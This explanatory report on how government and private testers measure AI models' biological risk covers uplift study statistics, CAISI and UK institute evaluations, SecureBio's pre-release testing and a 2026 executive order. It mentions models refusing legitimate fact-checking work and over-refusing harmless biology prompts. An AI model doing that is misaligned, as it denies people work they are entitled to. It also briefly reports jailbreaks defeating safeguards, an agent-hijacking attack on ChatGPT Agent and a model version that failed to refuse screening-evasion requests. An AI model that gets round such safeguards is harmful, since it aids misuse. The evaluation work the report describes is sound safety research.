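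The testers also noted that they had little time with each model and spent far less on each task than a human's work would have cost, so both scores may understate what the models could do. They tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and had to build workarounds for it. Their questions covered ordinary laboratory research, not knowledge of biological weapons. The center had no laboratory data on people working with o1, and it said it was "uncertain" how the model's abilities might translate into real-world risk.

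Another weakness is that LAB-Bench's questions are public, so a developer may have trained a model on them, even by accident. The center's biology test had no privately written questions, whereas the UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, partly to reduce this risk.

### Four ways to test a model

The 2024 tests relied mainly on question sets. Testers have three other main methods. Each is slower and more expensive than the one before, but comes closer to measuring what governments worry about.

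**Question sets** are the cheapest method and are best at showing that a model lacks knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because it may reflect memory, elimination of wrong options, or real understanding, and because knowing the answer is only part of doing the work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rated SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test substantially more informative than LAB-Bench, partly because SecureBio designed it to test the know-how that people pick up in practice.

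**Tasks with software tools** test what a model can do on a computer. The testers give the model a goal. The model proposes a command, the testers' software runs it in a closed environment and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the model finishes or reaches the step limit. These tasks reveal abilities that questions alone miss, as the sequence scores showed, but they cover only biology work done on a computer.

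In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that a general model and a specialized biological tool may together have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone. It cited early assessments in which general models could already choose and operate several biological tools. The forum wants evaluators to test the two in combination, including whether a model can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, but it accepts that the methods for doing so are still immature.

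In **expert red-teaming**, specialists test the model by conversing with it. OpenAI (2024) described several such exercises in the o1 system card, all done before the model had its safeguards. In one, biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, devised 34 scenarios to test whether the model could help create new threats. OpenAI reported that the experts rated 22 scenarios as medium risk and 12 as low. They found the model good at drawing together published literature but found no significant uplift over existing resources.

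Experts can follow up on vague answers and recognize plausible but useless ones, which an answer key cannot do. But they are poor stand-ins for novices because they know which questions to ask and can spot the model's mistakes. The Signature Science finding of "no significant uplift" was also the experts' estimate, since nobody attempted the same scenarios without the model for comparison.

**Controlled studies** make that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and counting how many succeed. They are the only one of the four methods that measures uplift directly, but also the easiest to run badly. In 2024 the center's testers listed them among several ways to improve on their own work.

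### A worked uplift study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps novices with a harmless task. They randomly assign 60 novices to two groups of 30. Each person has a week to grow baker's yeast, dilute the culture and count the living cells, and succeeds if the count is within 20 percent of a technician's. Both groups get the same bench setup and internet access, but only one gets the model. The graders do not know who is in which group.

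In the internet group, 9 people (30 percent) succeed, compared with 15 (50 percent) in the model group. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and the model group's success rate is 1.67 times as high.

The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both groups:

√(0.30 × 0.70/30 + 0.50 × 0.50/30) ≈ 0.124

The 95 percent confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −4 to +44 points. Because it includes zero, the researchers would have to report no statistically significant uplift, but the same data also fit an uplift of 40 points. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.87 to 3.2, so the model could have made no difference or tripled the novices' chances.

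If the true uplift is 20 points, a study with 30 people per group would detect it only a little more than one time in three. At that size, the observed difference must be about 24 points to reach significance, so any study that does detect the effect will overstate it. Detecting a true 20-point uplift four times in five requires about 90 people per group. With 120 per group and the same success rates, the confidence interval would shrink to between 8 and 32 points.

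Showing that a model is safe takes even more people. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small study often reflects only the study's size. A government that wants reassurance should decide in advance how much uplift it could tolerate, say 10 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls below that. If the true success rate were 30 percent in both groups, researchers would need about 330 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that uplift is below 10 points. At $15,000 a person, the study would cost nearly all of the center's annual appropriation.

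Some participants also break the rules. If one in five members of the internet group uses a chatbot, that group's success rate rises to 34 percent and the measured uplift drops to 16 points, even though the model is just as useful. To detect the smaller difference, the researchers would need about 145 people per group instead of 90. Keeping the internet group free of AI gets harder every year as AI is built into search engines and ordinary software.

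Some studies save money by having people write plans instead of doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) divides non-experts into three groups in a two-day study. The control group plans without the model and the treatment group plans with it, both on the first day only. The crossover group plans without the model on the first day, then uses it on the second day to improve its plans. Comparing the treatment group's first-day plans with those of the other two groups measures how much the model helps people who start from nothing. Comparing the crossover group's plans from the two days measures how much the model improves an existing plan.

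The comparison between the crossover group's two days is the weaker part of the design because nobody revises a plan without the model. People usually do better when they return to a problem the next day, even without help, and the model's measured effect would include that improvement. A fourth group that revised its plans unaided would fix this but add to the cost.

The result of a laboratory study can also mislead on its own. In a 2025 study by the research organization Active Site, language models gave novices no uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, although the result alone had seemed to support the view that it was the real barrier. Models from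 2026 gave correct advice more often. A null result therefore applies to the models that participants used, which developers may have replaced by the time the researchers publish.

### NIST's guidance for testers and developers

The center started with guidance for developers, and in January 2025 it released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), which sets out voluntary practices for those whose models people might deliberately use to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until March 15, 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order while the comment period was open. The center's news list, which NIST has kept updating, shows no final version, so the draft seems to have stopped there, leaving developers without finished federal advice on what to do about a dangerous result.

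The center resumed its guidance on testing in 2026, starting with the cheapest method, automated benchmarks. Its draft, AI 800-2, covers their use for language models and agents, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a deadline of March 31, 2026 for comments. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reported that the draft warned that benchmarks do not suit every purpose and work less well when humans are part of the process. The second limitation applies to uplift studies, which involve human participants.

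The center's 2026 companion paper on statistics, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze results. The trade news site Executive Gov highlighted the paper's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model gives the same answers every time it takes the 33-question cloning test, and gets 18 right. Its benchmark accuracy is 18 out of 33, or about 55 percent, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could be between about 38 and 72 percent, because 33 questions are a small sample of everything a person might ask about cloning. Generalized accuracy is the relevant figure for biological risk, since people who misuse a model will not limit themselves to the questions on the test.

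AI 800-3 also recommends generalized linear mixed models, provided that evaluators specify them correctly. These regressions can estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and can account for similarities between questions. The sequence set contains blocks of 40 questions of the same type, so a model that has learned the method for one type may get nearly all 40 right. The set's 600 questions would then provide less information than 600 unrelated ones. The 2024 error bars were calculated as if every question were independent, so they were probably too narrow for that set.

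The center released the last of the drafts, NIST SP 2400-801 on uplift, on November 24, 2026, two years after its testers wrote that studies of people in laboratories could give a better indication of a model's real-world impact. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027. The title, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, isn't limited to weapons, so the guide may also have to serve studies of productivity.

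A company measuring whether its programmers work faster can act on the best single estimate and correct itself later. A biosecurity tester cares most about the upper end of the interval around the estimate, and also needs a rule for what to publish. The guide will be most useful for biology if its final version specifies how much uplift a study must be able to rule out before anyone calls its result reassuring.

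The center has also worked on question sets with outside partners. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, and in October 2026 *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag 2026) presented the first resulting benchmark. Staff from the center and other government experts helped set its scope. The benchmark tests whether models help with chemistry that could serve either research or harm, and how well they recognize the risk. It does not cover biology, so the agreement had produced no biological benchmark after 20 months.

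### How far a score lies from a risk

Even with better statistics, a score still measures only answers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the research, focusing on how far the measurements in biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who worked for years at Signature Science.

Scores on separate skills can overstate or understate how much a model helps someone complete a whole project. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing all five is about 3 percent. If a model raises the odds at one stage to 90 percent, a benchmark for that stage would show a large gain, but the chance of finishing the project would rise only to about 6 percent. If the model instead raises the odds at every stage to 70 percent, no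 single benchmark would look alarming, yet the chance of finishing would rise to about 17 percent. If one stage is impossible, for instance because a supplier refuses to sell the materials, the chance is zero no matter how capable the model is.

Capability scores also don't account for safeguards. In the 2024 test, most of the publicly known tricks the center tried got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. Safeguards also block legitimate users. Turner tried to have AI agents fact-check the review but gave up because nearly every model refused to work on the subject.

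Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of Turner's argument, because a score can be useful without being an estimate of risk. Question sets are fast enough to run on every model, and the trend in their results can give early warning. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from below the expert score on SecureBio's virology test to comfortably above it. A government that had waited for laboratory studies would have learned of that change much later. Turner's argument also supports building better tests, such as ones aimed at practical know-how, rather than testing less.

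Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes treating an evaluation like any other experiment by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A LAB-Bench score can support a claim about whether a model can answer research questions, but not the claim that a novice could do the research.

Question sets can still serve as a warning about a model's biological capability, but they cannot provide reassurance once the model outscores experts. In 2024, models trailed experts badly on some question sets, which was good evidence that they would struggle with the harder work behind the questions. The center's testers wrote that year that a model outscoring the experts would call for other kinds of study.

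Those studies take months, and a developer may grant access for only days. The center could still run them after release. In 2024, it and the UK institute said they planned to run more extensive tests at that stage. The results would come too late for that release, but they would give the center a baseline for the developer's next model, which is likely to be at least as capable.

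## Biological tests since the renaming

The center has not published a follow-up study of that kind, and none appears on NIST's up-to-date list of the center's publications. Since June 2025 the center has published six evaluations of AI models, all of them Chinese. Only one includes a test written specifically for biology.

Most of the center's testing has no public report, so the published reports are a poor guide to its work as a whole. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its reports covered only seven models, including the two from 2024. The rest of the evidence on biology comes from remarks by developers and the work of other testers.

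### Six reports on Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed the center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first report, published on September 30, 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Lutnick presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, but contains no results on biology.

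The nearest finding is about safeguards in general. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick of wording that gets a model past its refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* said the harmful answers covered phishing, malware and "other restricted uses". Biology could fall under the last phrase, but the emphasis was on computer crime.

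In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported scores for hacking, software engineering, mathematics and scientific knowledge. Its next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

Both reports include general science exams, among them GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8 percent on it, against 86.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a harder subset of the questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. The center combined the three sciences into one score, so readers can't tell how well Kimi or DeepSeek did on biology, let alone on anything useful for a weapon.

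CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the only report with a biological test. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and NIST published the assessment on July 17.

Six days later the center published a joint exercise with the UK institute that covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) measured how well Moonshot AI's next model could exploit software flaws and attack a simulated company network. The center's assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, also covered only hacking. The center published it on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis for Anthropic.

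The center has also tested American models for biological capability, but the evidence comes from a developer, OpenAI. In September 2025 it wrote that it had been working with the center on chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. The announcement, reposted as *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), gave no biological results from the center.

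| Model | Report date | Tester | Biology covered? | Before release? | Results made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | The center | No biology result in NIST's summary | No | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | NIST |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | The center | Only within general science exams | No | Scores for each exam | CAISI |
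| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | The center | Only within general science exams | No | Scores for each exam, cost | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | The center | Yes, but safeguards only | No | Charts, with no figures for biology | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | The center and the UK institute | No, hacking only | After the online launch, before the planned release of the parameters | Hacking scores | UK AISI and CAISI |
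| GLM-5.3 | September 17, 2026 | The center | No, hacking only | No | Assessment of hacking ability | Fasano and colleagues |
| OpenAI models, not named | None | The center | Yes, capability | Not stated | Nothing on biology | *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* |

The Chinese models were all publicly available when the center reported on them, so no finding could have delayed their launch. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. The two institutes reported on July 23, four days before that deadline, when the company could still have kept the parameters private. A serious biological finding would have been most useful then, although Moonshot AI had no obligation to act on it.

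### What the GLM-5.2 test measured

The center wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and put them to GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and several American ones. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. To estimate how detailed each answer was, the center also counted how many of the relevant keywords for that question it contained. The center ran the questions once as written and again with public jailbreaks.

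GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the jailbreaks weren't much help to an attacker.

The size of these differences is hard to judge because CAISI published the biological results only as charts and did not disclose how many questions it asked. For the matching test on hacking, it disclosed that it used 30 requests and tried 30 jailbreaks. It probably held back more on biology to avoid pointing readers to the questions that worry the government. That is a sensible reason to withhold the questions themselves, but a weak reason to withhold their number.

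The more serious limitation is that the test, by the center's own description, "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". Suppose testers ask two models 100 sensitive questions. The first answers 60 and gets 6 right, and the second answers 20 and gets 18 right. Judged by compliance, the first looks three times as dangerous, even though it gave a third as many correct answers. Counting keywords doesn't solve this, since a wrong answer can contain all the right words.

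According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an evaluation may examine an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the change in what people can do when they have AI, and each supports different conclusions. The GLM-5.2 test examined safeguards, so it supports the claim that the model refuses less than its American competitors, but no claim about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

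Anyone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, as the center pointed out, so the center's safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The unrestricted model's ability in biology matters more than its safeguards, and the closest evidence in the report is again general science. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

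Each of those scores has a standard error of about 3 points. If the scores are independent, the 4.5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 4.2, so chance could easily explain it. On the hard selection of GPQA questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4 percent and GPT-5.5 got 95.5 percent. A model that anyone can download was therefore close in general science to a leading American model that had filters around it. This makes a proper test of the open model's biological capability more urgent, but the center has not published one for any Chinese model.

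### What the center did with American models

The reports on Chinese models also contain some evidence about American models, which the center used for comparison. It ran the science and hacking tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards, which are on in the public versions, are separate programs, such as classifiers that scan a conversation and block it. So the center had the access it would need for a useful biology test of these models, at least after release.

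Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and even with that access, CAISI left this training in place for every model in the report. This hardly matters for GPQA, since few models refuse an exam question about genetics, but it matters a great deal for questions closely related to weapons, which the models may refuse.

The safeguards tests used the public versions of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The center has therefore published one biological finding about American models since its renaming, which is that they refuse more sensitive questions than Chinese models do. It published this only as a comparison in a report on another developer's model.

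OpenAI's 2025 announcement gives much more detail about the center's security work than about its biology work. The center found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections, according to CyberScoop. The center's researchers then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

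OpenAI described the UK institute's testing of its biological safeguards in detail. Only the UK institute is on record as having attacked those safeguards, though summaries such as LLMBase's, which put the two institutes' work side by side, could lead readers to credit all of it to "government testers". The US center's contribution was on capability, and OpenAI is the only public source for it.

### What the UK institute has published

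UK AISI has also tested models' biological capability, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares them with PhD-level experts. Models first matched the experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and the best later exceeded them by up to 60 percent. On advice about failed experiments, the best models were up to 90 percent better than the experts. If the experts had scored 40 out of 100, for example, a model 90 percent better would have scored 76.

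The institute also tested whether the models' advice works in a laboratory. By late 2024, models could write protocols that its graders judged accurate, and the institute has since shown that people can carry out such protocols. This result is closer to real-world risk than any biological result the center has published. It does not cover the hard part for a novice, which is following the protocol without an expert's laboratory skills.

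These figures describe the best systems the institute had tested at the time. They are good evidence of the general direction, but they don't show how a particular new model did or whether anyone tested it before release. Each figure is also an "up to" figure, meaning it gives the best result, and the typical result was presumably lower.

The British work partly makes up for the center's silence. American officials can learn from it directly because the two institutes work together, a collaboration the AI Security Institute has described as successful. But the UK institute has no more power than the center to demand access, as Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 showed.

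### SecureBio and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

The fullest public account of a biological test before the release of a new American model comes from SecureBio, a private nonprofit. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, describes its work on the OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

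SecureBio tested several versions of the same model. One had the ordinary public safeguards. In another, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers around the model but left its trained refusals. A third, which OpenAI calls "railfree", had neither kind of biological safeguard. The center's GLM-5.2 report includes no version comparable to the railfree one.

The testers found no distinct step change in capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable, as earlier models had been, and did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. In tests of safeguards, the important finding was that an early version without the classifiers rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Earlier OpenAI models without classifiers had refused such requests. SecureBio reported the problem, and the updated version refused every request.

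The flaw mattered even though versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, because the trained refusals are the backup when a classifier fails. For example, if the classifiers catch 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses nine in ten of the rest, one request in 200 succeeds. If the model refuses none of the rest, one in 20 succeeds, ten times as many. The two layers probably fail on some of the same requests, so the real benefit of the second is smaller, but it's still worth having.

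An outside tester found a weakness and the developer fixed it before release, as supporters of pre-deployment tests hope will happen. The process took three weeks and required no classified knowledge, though three weeks is too short for a controlled study with novices.

SecureBio also tests models after release. Its BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three groups, ranging from topics SecureBio thought developers should block for everyone to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the prompts on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most models gave stable results, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent in early November.

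Including harmless questions shows whether a model refuses too much, which the center's test may not have measured. By the center's measure, a model that refused every biological question would get a perfect score, though it would be useless to a medical student. The change over a month also means that a single test of safeguards goes out of date quickly. The center's July 2026 comparison of American and Chinese safeguards may no longer hold for the American models, whose developers can adjust them at any time.

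### Tests by OpenAI and its other partners

OpenAI ran further biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, some alone and some with other partners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several that were new to Turner. Most of these concern how a model might help a trained scientist, the kind of uplift the center's 2024 question sets were least able to measure.

In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. Training data could contain the answers to LAB-Bench, which the center used in 2024. But Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so each one accounts for nearly 5 percent of the total.

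Another test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether the model can invent new methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI scored each method's accuracy and novelty separately, so an accurate textbook method would not count as creative.

The research organization Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project the model could run on its own, using a simulation of a well-equipped laboratory and harmless organisms. Without further instructions, the model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data in a project that would take weeks in reality. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have "an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". Without an agreed threshold, even careful measurements don't settle when a developer should act, and government testers would face the same problem.

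OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a railfree version of the model in a secure setting, using open-ended prompts like those a non-expert attacker might use. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI published this conclusion but withheld the details because it thought they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

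This early trial had two experts and no comparison group, and its verdict is their judgment. Other experts, or more specific questions, might have got more from the model. The form of publication still worked, because readers learned what the experts did, which version they used and what they concluded, without learning anything dangerous.

None of the passages Turner quoted credits the center. This is weak evidence that the center wasn't involved, because he chose tests he hadn't seen before, which would have excluded a routine check by a government partner.

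### What private testing leaves uncovered

Private testers now do much of what experts once expected the government to do. They test American models before release, with safeguards removed, and at least sometimes lead developers to change what they release. SecureBio also runs the same prompts on many companies' models, so the results can be compared. Such comparisons had been one of the main arguments for a government tester.

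Unlike the center, non-government testers such as SecureBio choose their questions without access to classified knowledge, unless a government shares it. They also differ in working at the developer's invitation, so a company can choose a different tester next time. Some help build what they assess. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that its staff supplied developers with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which several companies used directly in designing frontier models. This work is useful, but SecureBio may sometimes be testing the effect of its own advice.

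Sharing methods could make private results easier to trust. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, started the working group on evaluation practice with technical help from SecureBio. The group includes experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The center's most detailed reports since 2025 are about Chinese models, and a common method could make it easier for Chinese developers to accept an American tester's findings about biology. So far the group works on methods and reporting and doesn't test models itself.

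The Belfer Center at Harvard has proposed making private testers a formal part of the system. Its August 2026 report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers four subjects under prevention: the biological risks of general-purpose models, biological data, specialized AI tools, and DNA orders together with laboratory rules. The part on general-purpose models describes current "critical gaps". The report argues more broadly that abilities once limited to state weapons programs are becoming available to new actors, partly through AI.

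Under the Belfer Center's separate proposal for licensed private auditors, CAISI would do less testing and more of NIST's longstanding work of defining how to measure things. With about three biologists, CAISI could manage that more easily than testing every new model. But an auditor who enforces safeguards doesn't necessarily measure the model's underlying capability, and the government would still have to supply the classified knowledge.

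Specialized biological models are the largest gap in testing. Private testers have concentrated on chatbots, and none of the center's published evaluations covers a biological design tool, although its chemistry and biology team works on such models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus, so the National Academies' March 2025 finding that no tool could design a virus from scratch is out of date.

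Developers can see misuse that outside testers cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that since December 2025 it had stopped five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern were doing significant research of this kind and "routinely evade our access controls", but it did not treat the cases as a sign that an attack was near.

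Bettelheim and Owens reported that Anthropic's most recent models restrict biological queries that people could misuse. If skilled users still get past such restrictions, the government needs to measure what the model can do for them as well as how many questions it declines.

### How to read the center's silence

If the center has not published a biological result for a model, it may not have run a test, the result may be classified, an agreement with the developer may prevent publication, or officials may have decided to keep the result private.

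The lack of a published result is stronger evidence that the center didn't run a test if the center usually publishes its results. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that it tested a certain American model for biological capability, and that it publishes 5 percent of such results. If it publishes nothing, the chance that it ran the test is still 69 percent. Now suppose it publishes 80 percent of its results on Chinese models, because the White House told it to. For a Chinese model with the same starting chance, publishing nothing lowers the chance from 70 percent to 32 percent. Although these percentages are invented, the lack of a published result is in fact informative about Chinese models and almost worthless as evidence about American ones.

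UK AISI and CAISI had probably not tested Kimi K3 for biology when they reported on it. They published a week after its launch, described their work as preliminary, and explained that the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Confidentiality can't be the reason for the missing biology results, since they had published plenty of unflattering results about the same model.

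A missing result does not necessarily mean that the center never tested a model for biological misuse. The center's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has no section on the subject, but by July the center had run its safeguards tests on the model as a comparison for GLM-5.2, and these appear to have included the biological questions. It did the same with Kimi K2.6, which never got its own report. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, the center had a set of biological questions ready and could have run it with little effort. It more likely than not did so without publishing the results, though no document confirms this.

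OpenAI says the 2025 tests of its models took place, but no results have been published. Classification is unlikely to be the reason, because NIST lists leading unclassified evaluations among the center's duties and OpenAI discussed the work openly. The more likely obstacle is the voluntary agreement, whose terms neither side has published. Staff at the center may also have thought the results were not worth a report once the models were out of date.

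By 2026 the agreements explain less of the lack of published biology results. The center published hacking scores for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, and it used versions with some safeguards off. An agreement that allows this probably doesn't forbid all mention of biology. If the center did test such models for biology, the remaining explanations are that it used classified questions or that officials considered the subject too sensitive. The job advertisement of May 2026 asked for a top-secret clearance, which makes the use of classified questions more plausible than it was a year earlier.

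Sensitivity can justify withholding questions and methods, but it's a poor reason to withhold a conclusion. OpenAI published the conclusion of its two pandemic experts without the details, and SecureBio told the public in one sentence that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a step change. The center could do the same. Even a list of the models it has tested for biological risks, with dates, would partly meet a request that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made in September. He wants the public to know that the most powerful American models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks".

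It is unclear whether the center tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risk. OpenAI gave SecureBio biological access three weeks before release, so it could also have given the center a version to test, and it had named the center as a biosecurity partner earlier in the year. Neither fact shows that a test took place. If one did, the result has not been shared beyond the center, OpenAI and whichever agencies received it. NIST has listed no new evaluation of any model since that of GLM-5.3.

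## The 2026 executive order and control of the findings

The center had gone silent about American models well before the summer of 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second system for testing frontier models, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) and limited to hacking. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports. By then, two White House officials were helping to run the center.

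### What the order sets up

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces Executive Order 14409 to alarm about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company said in April could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Federal agencies rushed to get access to it. An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, but the version Trump signed gave it 30. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

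Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out the process.

1. The Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and others from the Defense Department.
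3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Trump added that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order contains no penalty for developers that ignore the process.

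The government's window in step 4 can open up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to selected companies, though summaries often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected companies on September 1 and to the public on October 15, the window could open on August 2, 74 days before public release. But "up to 30 days" could also mean three days, and the text gives no schedule for a model that goes straight to the public.

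The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's leading role significant because it lets an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, decide which commercial models are covered. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and nobody outside the government can comment on them. The firm also expected that if participation is wide, companies could come to feel obliged to join the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned instead that major developers may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find problems. It also noted that the order relies on money Congress had already provided.

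Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the order and a national security memorandum that followed within days. According to the full title of the CSIS commentary, accelerationists, who want AI to advance with few restraints, are still in charge. Klare is more convincing on hacking, where the government now has a benchmark, a threshold and a deadline, but the order changes nothing on biology.

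### Biology and the threshold

The order does not contain the words "biology" or "biological". The benchmark measures hacking, the threshold is a level of hacking ability, and the trusted partners' role is to protect computer systems. The order mentions NIST once, in the list of officials whom the three departments must consult as they design the process. NIST is not on the shorter list of people the NSA director consults about the threshold, and the order does not mention the center.

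Suppose the threshold were 80 out of 100. A general model that scored 90 for both hacking and biology would be covered. A model that scored 60 for hacking and 95 for biology would not be, and neither would one that designs viral genomes but cannot write software.

The general models that are best at hacking also tend to be very good at biology, so few of the largest chatbots are likely to be dangerous in biology yet fall below the order's hacking threshold. Once the government has access to one of these chatbots, it might ask it biological questions as well. Whether it may do so depends on the developer, since the order makes access subject to "use" requirements that the two sides have to agree on. Specialized biological models such as Evo 2, however, would never reach a hacking threshold, however dangerous their designs became.

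Government review could also miss flaws in small updates. Sacks said the government would review only models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not each new version number. The flaw SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn was in the model's refusals, not its capability, so a rule based on jumps in capability would not catch it, even if the rule covered biology.

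A separate order or program might cover biology instead, and the nearest candidate is the center's own agreements with developers. Desmarais (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*, reported in May that the center would evaluate the three companies' models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks before release. The center's published duties cover the same three subjects, so Desmarais may be describing its general remit rather than the wording of the agreements. The agreements are voluntary and are with one small office.

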